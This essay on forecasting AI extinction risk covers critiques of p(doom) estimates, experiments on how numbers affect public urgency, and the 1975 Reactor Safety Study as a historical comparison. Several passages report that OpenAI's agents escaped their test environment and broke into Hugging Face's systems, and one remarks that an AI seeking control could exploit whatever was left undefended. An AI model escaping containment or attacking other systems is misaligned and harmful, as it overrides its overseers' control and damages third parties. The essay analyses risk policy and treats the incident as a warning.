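Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument from political philosophy that would apply even if a forecaster happened to be right. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a burdensome rule must be able to explain it to the people it burdens. If the rule depends on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that explanation, and a forecaster who relied on intuition cannot.

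Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on open models, which are AI models that a developer publishes for anyone to download and modify. Small companies and researchers who use these models would lose them. If they asked why, an official could tell them only that certain experts feel the risk is about 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to a company using such a figure for its own decisions.

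The principle is less favourable to developers than it looks. A government that lets companies build superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, because it believes the risk is acceptable, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Stuart Russell objects that nobody has justified this exposure to the public. Someone who thinks a state is more responsible for what it forbids than for what it allows could still side with Narayanan and Kapoor, but most states accept a duty to stop some people from endangering others.

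An official can also explain a rule without a probability. If a model helped testers design a virus, the official can describe the test to the companies that want to publish the model. The legitimacy argument is strongest against policies based only on a probability estimate.

### Policies that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They would still use forecasts of measurable effects such as job losses, because people can check those.

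*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper from the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, develops this advice. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will remain in control of it. It therefore argues that governments should try to reduce uncertainty and prepare for catastrophes through resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from damage. It also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The paper presents its account as the median outcome and does not attempt probabilities. Someone could accept the whole account as the most likely future and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, because a median does not rule out the worst cases.

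In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted multiplying probabilities by losses for pandemics, where there are past cases. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, published before Covid-19, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 expert panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the same calculation for extinction by AI and described warnings of such an extinction as sincere but wrong.

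In a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. Englander accepted their advice to choose policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

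Stockpiling vaccines passes both tests, as does requiring developers to report accidents, which costs little and gives early warning. A pause in development could do great good if the risk is high but would mostly waste money and time if it is negligible. Leaving developers alone would avoid that waste but could do great harm if the risk is high. A government that has to choose between these two cannot satisfy both tests, so its choice implies a view of the risk, as the economists argue any policy does.

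Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter, argued that if space agencies were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to close the agencies. A p(doom) estimate for AI likewise depends on what the forecaster expects companies and governments to do. To judge a policy, an official needs one estimate with the policy and one without it, and there are no past cases on which to base either.

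### Scientists who call the percentages unscientific

Several prominent scientists say that nobody can estimate the risk, but still make judgements about it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is also an estimate. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, avoids this inconsistency. In an AFP report carried by Gulf News, he called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" and said the situation was still controllable, but urged governments to regulate anyway.

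Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies the formula that risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard might be a 1 per cent chance of high water in a year, the exposure 10 million dollars' worth of houses, and the vulnerability the 30 per cent of their value that the water would destroy. The risk is then 30,000 dollars a year. Benthall argues that for AI the hazard is vague and the vulnerability unknown. In many scenarios people are killed by a virus or a nuclear weapon, so the relevant facts come from virology and nuclear strategy, and AI researchers have not established them. If someone could engineer a virus that kills everyone, AI may only make it arrive sooner. He concludes that governments should spend more on public health, although he also favours regulating AI.

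How much sooner matters because countries need years to build better defences. The formula also fits less well when an AI system seeks control for itself, since the system could look for whatever people had left undefended.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal (2026), who have long criticised environmentalists for exaggerating the dangers of technology, recommend checking each step on the path to a catastrophe. They apply this to a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers concluded that nuclear war might kill billions of people but could not cause extinction, because there are too few usable warheads. They thought deliberate warming could plausibly cause extinction, because AI might secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The two writers ask why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads.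 This is a good objection, but correcting the inconsistency could just as easily make extinction look more likely as less likely.

Some critics of probability estimates would rather judge AI by the catastrophes it might plausibly cause, since a war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable whether or not anyone survived. They are less worried about loss of control, and compare incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find its faults. But the agents broke into another company's systems during their test, so the incident is a poor example of a contained experiment.

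### Why a bad estimate is not evidence of safety

Showing that a 10 per cent estimate of extinction risk is guesswork does not show that the risk is 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. Similarly, an inspector who discovers that a colleague invented the safety figures for a bridge has lost a reason to believe the figures, but has gained no reason to think the bridge is safe.

An official's next step depends on the decision rule. Russell's rule puts the burden of proof on developers, so the lack of a reliable estimate counts against them. A cost-benefit analyst who discards the 10 per cent estimate still has to judge whether the risk is above Jones's break-even level of about 0.3 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates does not help with that judgement.

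"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that companies will adopt AI slowly and that people will stay in control of it, which would make a sudden catastrophe less likely. Other people can check both claims against what happens. An AI system that escapes its test environment counts against the claim about control, and a decade in which developers contain every such failure would count in its favour.

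## The charge that numbers drain urgency, and the experiments that test it

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that unreliable figures will frighten governments into restricting AI. Other critics of risk management worry, by contrast, that figures make people calmer about a danger than they should be. They claim that very large death tolls dull people's feelings, that people treat small probabilities as zero, that alarm gives way to bargaining over how much of a danger to accept once it has a number, and that people argue about whether the number is right instead of dealing with the danger.

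Psychologists have run experiments that bear on all four, though most of them concern subjects other than AI.

### Hazards and risks

One version of the charge is more about the word "risk" than about numbers. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how Americans who used to talk about environmental hazards began to talk about risks in the 1970s. People try to get rid of hazards. If there is an open pit beside the path children take to school, everybody agrees that someone should fill it or fence it off. But people sometimes choose to take risks, as investors do, because they hope to gain from them. So anyone who calls the pit a risk has partly accepted that we should ask whether a fence is worth the money.

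Winner also thought that the language of risk causes delay. A geneticist who studied people living near Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, reported that the chemicals might have caused much of the damage to residents' chromosomes, but he urged caution because he had no control group. Winner complained that caution had come to mean waiting for better research, when it could have meant dealing with the suspected cause. Oil companies used the language of risk too. Mobil ran an advertisement pointing out that lawn mowers, bathtubs and stairs also injure people.

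Winner made an exception for dangers that nobody understands. He thought "risk" was the right word for early research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, because the uncertainty was so great. Extinction by AI is more like that research than like the pit, since it has no victims yet and nobody can point to it. But Winner also feared that regulators might approve every new genetic technique unless somebody could show a substantial risk in numbers.

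That rule would put the burden of proof on whoever feared the harm, whereas Stuart Russell's numerical limit puts it on developers. So the outcome Winner feared depends mostly on who must produce the number. His examples show that industry found the language of risk useful, but he gives no case in which a different word led to a stricter law. People would also weigh AI's benefits whatever they called its dangers.

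### Threats to stop and conditions to manage

Scholars of international relations have studied a similar choice of words. The Copenhagen School, a group of security theorists, uses "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as an existential threat so that emergency measures become acceptable. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that presenting an issue as a risk is a different kind of politics, in which governments work over the long term to manage the conditions that make harm possible, instead of trying to stop a threat that causes harm directly.

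A government that treated an AI system as a threat might seize the computers it runs on. If it treated the system as a risk, it would ask what made such a system possible, perhaps a race between companies or poor security at their data centres, and bring in licences, inspections and compulsory accident reports. Securitization is faster and gives officials more power, but it sacrifices debate and the chance to find out that they have the wrong target. Riskification lets them act on a danger that is still uncertain and keep acting for decades, but it never requires them to do anything drastic.

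Corry links the politics of risk with precaution and Winner links it with delay, but both could be right about different systems. Officials can take precautions where they may act on dangerous conditions before anyone has measured the harm, but they will be late where they must wait for the measurement.

Treating a danger as a security matter can also set countries against one another. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues that this happened with climate change, which became harder to tackle jointly once it was a question of national interest. AI may be more vulnerable to this, because a government can see a rival's AI as the threat. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in which conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United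 States. Some of the conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

### Large death tolls

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, is the best-known proponent of the idea that large numbers numb people. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, people gave roughly twice as much money to a named girl in Mali as to a charity appeal that described millions of hungry people in statistics. When the appeal combined the girl's story with the statistics, people gave much less than they did for the girl alone. The result supports the claim that statistics can weaken a feeling, but a gift of a dollar or two to charity is weak evidence of how people want governments to spend taxes.

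Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see human extinction as different in kind from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. They asked 1,251 British and 855 American people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly all ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 and 100 per cent. People who chose the second gap thought extinction was uniquely bad.

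Different groups read different versions of the question.

| Version | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| The text mentions humanity's long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

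Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think about the victims and forget the future that extinction would prevent. The percentages include only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

This is not numbness. Of eight billion people, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent would kill 6.4 billion, and killing the rest would add 1.6 billion deaths. Someone who cared only about deaths, and equally about each one, would find the first gap four times as large. People who had stopped feeling anything would hardly have changed their answers when the victims were zebras. In another of the studies, most of the 183 American participants felt strongly that humanity must prevent its own extinction, and on average they rated work to reduce the risk as more important than other areas of government.

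### Small probabilities

Some critics of extinction warnings treat the risk as practically zero. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a newspaper article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and to an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of it. A very small published figure can also lead people to treat a risk as practically zero, as critics said of the summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

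Ordinary people seem not to do this with extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely extinction was, from any cause, within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent in America and 15 per cent in China, and about three-quarters of each group said at least 1 per cent. These probabilities are higher than the one at which spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's model. The median American respondent thought the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk, which is between the 8.1 per cent that Jones got when he varied his assumptions and the 15.8 per cent at his starting values.

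Asked how likely human extinction would have to be for it to become governments' very highest priority, the median American respondent said 30 per cent and the median Chinese respondent 40 per cent. A cost-benefit analyst would find these thresholds strangely high, because almost no other problem would have a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The answers also contradict one another. About 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71 per cent put the risk below the probability they said would justify that priority. At least a third must have given both answers. People may have given a percentage only because the survey asked for one.

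### Bargaining

If Winner is right, people should want less done about extinction once they weigh it against other things. One result from Coleman and colleagues fits this. When 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Most people in another group, who considered extinction by itself, put it first. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that setting a danger beside others lowers its rank. The ranking question did not mention probabilities.

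Coleman and colleagues also tested the effect of teaching people to use probabilities. They gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in calculating expected losses, including an exercise about a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Afterwards everyone divided limited resources between preventing extinction and problems such as health care, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other problem) to 3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68.

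So the training neither reduced urgency nor increased it, but it did affect the estimates. The median probability of extinction was 12 per cent in the untrained group and 5 per cent in the trained one, which is some evidence that practice with numbers makes extinction seem less likely. A separate experiment with 1,000 Americans tested a way to raise priorities. Half of them first considered a risk to a city of a million people, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. Their median required probability fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but their priorities hardly changed.

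Both experiments are evidence against the claim that numbers turn alarm into bargaining, but neither is a clean test of it, because every participant had to divide resources, so even the people without training were bargaining. To test Winner's claim properly, a researcher would have to give one group a description of a danger and another group the same description with a probability attached, and ask both whether they would tolerate the danger.

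Probabilities can also leave out what people care about. A driver and a bystander might face the same 1 per cent chance of death, but only the driver agreed to it. *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (Margolis) describes the prevailing view that experts judge by quantities, while the public also asks whether people chose the danger, whether they can trust whoever manages it, and what it means for future generations. Extinction by AI does badly on all three. An analyst could add weights for consent and trust, but people would disagree about how large the weights should be. *The Songlines of Risk* (Jasanoff, 1999) argues that the methods of quantitative risk assessment already contain cultural values about responsibility, cause and uncertainty.

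### Arguments over the figure

A single figure such as "10 per cent" gives opponents an obvious target. A communicator might instead give a range, or avoid numbers and say there is "a serious risk".

Readers can also misjudge probabilities that are expressed in words. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarises climate science. The panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90 per cent, but many readers took it to mean far less. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside the phrase, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the study in 24 countries.

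Some officials fear that admitting uncertainty makes people distrust everything else they say. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

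Across the four experiments, giving the uncertainty as a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and describing it in a sentence lowered trust by 0.55. If answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 54 per cent chance that a random person shown no uncertainty would trust the figure more than a random person shown a range, and about a 65 per cent chance that they would trust it more than someone shown the sentence. If showing uncertainty had no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent. A range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

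The researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who saw 3.9 per cent alone. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with 10,519 people and figures about Covid-19. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 per cent of people in various studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

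These results favour publishing a range over publishing a single figure or none. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, as long as readers also saw the central estimate, a range of 17,000 to 215,000 for a fall in unemployment did not significantly reduce trust, even though its top was more than twelve times its bottom. But all of these figures describe the present or the past and come from official counts or surveys. People may be less forgiving of a range in a forecast of extinction, which rests on no count. They might correctly take a range from 0.1 to 50 per cent as an admission that nobody knows the risk.

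Experts' disagreement about the figure also leads to arguments about the experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about a catastrophe, and it concludes that ignorance makes people complacent. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who takes up forecasting applies here too, since worried people may be the ones who read safety research. Surveying more people would not settle which explanation is right, even with as many as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

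### When people ignore the odds

Cass Sunstein has described a tendency that runs against this charge, which he calls probability neglect. When a possible harm is vivid and frightening, people focus on the harm and give little thought to how likely it is. The effect can be strong. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would pay a median of 7 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and 10 dollars to avoid a 99 per cent chance. That is only 43 per cent more for a chance 99 times as large. When the harm was losing 20 dollars, the amounts were 1 dollar and 18 dollars, which is close to the expected loss.

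Probability neglect could explain why a 10 per cent chance of extinction makes headlines. CBS News put it as "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'", which also means a chance of up to 90 per cent that AI will not. A reader who neglects the odds notices only "could kill all humans", and would be about as alarmed by 1 per cent. If so, the number does not reduce urgency, but it does not inform readers either, because their alarm would be out of proportion to the evidence. Sunstein regards this as a reason for governments to rely on calculation rather than public fear.

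Coleman's respondents thought human extinction fairly likely but still ranked it behind homelessness, so they did not behave like people who were afraid of a shock. The most likely explanation is that they could picture a homeless person more easily than the end of the human race.

### Messages about extinction by AI

Researchers have tested messages about AI directly, but they varied the subject of the message and not the probability in it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

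The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. This is evidence against some critics' prediction that talk of extinction would distract people from those harms, at least for individuals who have just read a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention.

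Raising concern is easier than getting people to do something about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst overall.

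Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and respond weakly to anything unconnected to their own lives. All three would also apply to a warning with no number in it. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI and wanted to know which messages work, so they had good reason to be accurate. But their method only ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last can still persuade people.

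Engagious came closest to comparing warnings with events. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. In July 2026 its script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that a catastrophe now seemed plausible to them, and that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect".

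This was a weak experiment. Engagious gives no sample size, used no control group, and changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by adding a line admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious was also looking for the best argument in favour of regulation. Still, the difference between the rounds is what we would expect from the shock experiment, since a real attack is easier to picture than a chief executive's opinion. The participants supported specific rules, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

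### Officials

Hardly any of this research involves policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that studies of political elites are scarce. It mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Such surveys record what officials think about AI, so they cannot show whether an official who reads "a 5 per cent chance" does more than one who reads "a serious chance".

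Officials may react differently from the public. Finance ministries routinely compare numbers, so they might never consider paying to reduce a danger that has none. Trained analysts might also neglect probabilities less than people imagining an electric shock. But an official who wants to do nothing can ask for a better estimate, as Winner feared, whereas participants in an online survey gain nothing by delaying.

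### What moved governments

The best-known warning about extinction by AI contained no probability. In May 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By that November, according to *Big bang, low bar*, the question had come up in the White House and Downing Street, and Britain had held an international summit on AI safety. Probability estimates were also circulating, including a median of 5 per cent from a survey of AI researchers, so this attention can't be credited to the statement alone.

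The public hardly reacted to the 2023 statement or the summit. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through both and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. They argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, insiders and lobbyists mostly decide it.

By 2025, several company leaders had publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. The Hugging Face attack came later, and its full extent emerged in August 2026. By September, the proposals before Congress included a permanent ban on superintelligence. This order of events suggests that the attack created an urgency that the estimates had not.

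It cannot prove that. In the same September, Amodei called for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10 per cent, so politicians heard a new warning and a new number within weeks of the attack. The earlier estimates may also have prepared them to take the attack seriously. Without years of talk about losing control of AI, they might have treated it as an ordinary computer crime. We cannot know what Congress would have done without the attack, or without the numbers. The proposals may also never become law, and the politicians who introduced them may only have been responding to the news.

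Even if incidents prompt governments to act more than probabilities do, a government that waits for an incident is relying on AI to cause small disasters before a total one. An official who counts on this is implicitly estimating its likelihood, which nobody knows.

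## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the record of reactor accidents since

In the early 1970s, American officials knew little more about the likelihood of a reactor disaster than we now know about the likelihood of extinction by AI. By 1975, commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/*n* rule, that record showed only that the chance of a meltdown was below about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. Officials wanted a much smaller number, and they commissioned a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, to calculate one. Reactors have now run long enough to compare its results with the accident record.

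### Estimates before the study

In 1957, while Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history of the Reactor Safety Study, reports that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number could exist.

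When Brookhaven repeated the work in 1965 for larger reactors, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the results, but it tried to estimate how likely such an accident was. Wellock (2021) describes two attempts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A contractor with little operating data concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's staff considered these figures useless.

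Engineers disagreed even more about emergency shutdown, in which control rods stop the nuclear reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that a shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. A reactor needs an emergency shutdown about once a year, so 1,000 reactors would have about one failure a year. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance of failure at 2.4 in 10¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Even the lowest of these was about 40 billion times General Electric's figure.

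Engineers can reach probabilities this small by multiplying the failure rates of separate devices. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 attempts and are independent, all five fail at once in one of 10¹⁵ attempts. Epler allowed for common-cause failure, in which a single fault, such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect, disables several devices at once. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

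### How the study calculated the risk of a meltdown

By the early 1970s opponents of nuclear power were using the 1957 report against the AEC, and a senator was demanding its unpublished update. The AEC promised a new study that would include probabilities. In March 1972 Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Some commissioners hoped the results would reassure the public. In May 1973, before he had done much of the detailed work, Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects, and they told him to go ahead.

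The team had about 60 members and took three years. They analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. For each mishap that might start an accident, they drew an event tree and used fault trees to calculate the probability at each fork.

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) gives an example event tree for a small broken pipe. The first question is whether the reactor shuts down. If it does, the next is whether high-pressure pumps can replace the water leaking out. If they cannot, valves may lower the pressure enough for other pumps to take over. If that fails too, and no other source of water is available, the fuel overheats. To estimate deaths, Rasmussen's team worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people nearby.

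The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 50 times the one in a million that the AEC had expected. It gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, which for a core melt means a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The study predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody, because nearly all the radioactive material would stay in the building or in the soil beneath it. It put the probability of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year.

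The Reactor Safety Study found that most of the danger came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

### The summary and the Lewis review

Few people read the whole study. Many more read the executive summary, which concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking a populated area. The summary also compared reactors with hazards such as plane crashes, for which there are frequency data, although the reactor risks were calculated and had large uncertainties. These comparisons counted only early deaths. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the team had calculated 170 extra cancers a year, which would add up to several thousand, most of them within a few decades.

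Congressman Morris Udall complained that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, then appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method as sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They blamed a lack of data, poor statistics and an inability to put numbers on common-cause failures. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

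Other mistakes made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulators and did not account for people's ability to improvise. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of which were important to safety. The operators made emergency repairs and shut the reactor down safely.

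One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a meltdown was much less likely than experience alone could show. The 200 reactor-years of experience could support only an upper limit of 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's calculated figure was 300 times lower, so confidence in it depended entirely on its event trees and fault trees.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against using the absolute values of the risks uncritically, but it kept the method. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his review showed the safety of reactors to be less certain than people had thought, not that reactors were less safe. Udall said Rasmussen had tried to "quantify things that aren't quantifiable". John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, replied that the industry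 relied on strict standards and several layers of backup, and that no nuclear accident had killed anyone at a power plant in more than 20 years. Henry Kendall, a physicist and critic of the industry, answered that an accident-free record proved nothing about the future.

### Three Mile Island

The record ended on 28 March, ten weeks after the NRC's statement. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps in a cooling system failed, and a maintenance mistake had disabled their backups. A valve opened to relieve the pressure, as it should, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

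This was a small leak made worse by human error, the type of accident that Rasmussen's team had flagged. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen that operators would turn off the pumps, and the Surry reactor they had studied was a different make. But they had correctly predicted that the building would contain most of the radioactive material.

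Lochbaum quotes an NRC official, Robert Bernero, who said in 1983 that the nuclear community had been too preoccupied with using PRA to show that reactors met a safety goal and had neglected using it to manage risks.

American reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. If the probability of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing one in that time was 2 per cent. At the top of the team's range, the chance was about 10 per cent. One accident was too little evidence to show which figure was right.

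### The industry's replies

EPRI, the power companies' research institute, accepted most of Lewis's criticisms but not his view that the error could go either way. It calculated that the study's probabilities could be too low by at most a factor of 4 and were most likely too high by a factor of 12. The factor of 12 would put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year. EPRI also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported Lewis's main complaint. Yet *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an EPRI report for the view that the bounds were not necessarily "greatly understated".

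The industry also started a research programme in 1981 to prevent new rules on severe accidents. By 1984 it had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated.

### Counting reactor accidents

The world's reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, about one core melt would be expected. The three famous accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. A wider count would include smaller melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

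| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years per event | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 6,700 | 3 |
| Melted cores | 5 | 4,000 | 5 |
| Melted cores, without Chernobyl | 4 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted cores, with the three smaller melts | 8 | 2,500 | 8 |

Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design very different from anything Rasmussen's team studied, so it is a poor test of their work. Whether Fukushima counts as one event or three depends on the question. It counts as three for someone who lives near a single reactor and wants to know how often a core melts. But the three melts had one cause, so a statistician cannot treat them as independent pieces of evidence.

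Even the lowest count in the table is three accidents where the estimate predicted one, but that is not very surprising. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent. The upper end of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, matches the count of melted cores exactly. The United States has had one core melt among commercial reactors of the type the team studied, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one was about 22 per cent at the team's central estimate and 2 per cent at EPRI's most likely figure.

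The record is much harder to reconcile with the earlier estimates. If the probability had been one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 750,000. Rasmussen's team was off by a factor of perhaps 3 to 8, and the experts before them by more than a hundred.

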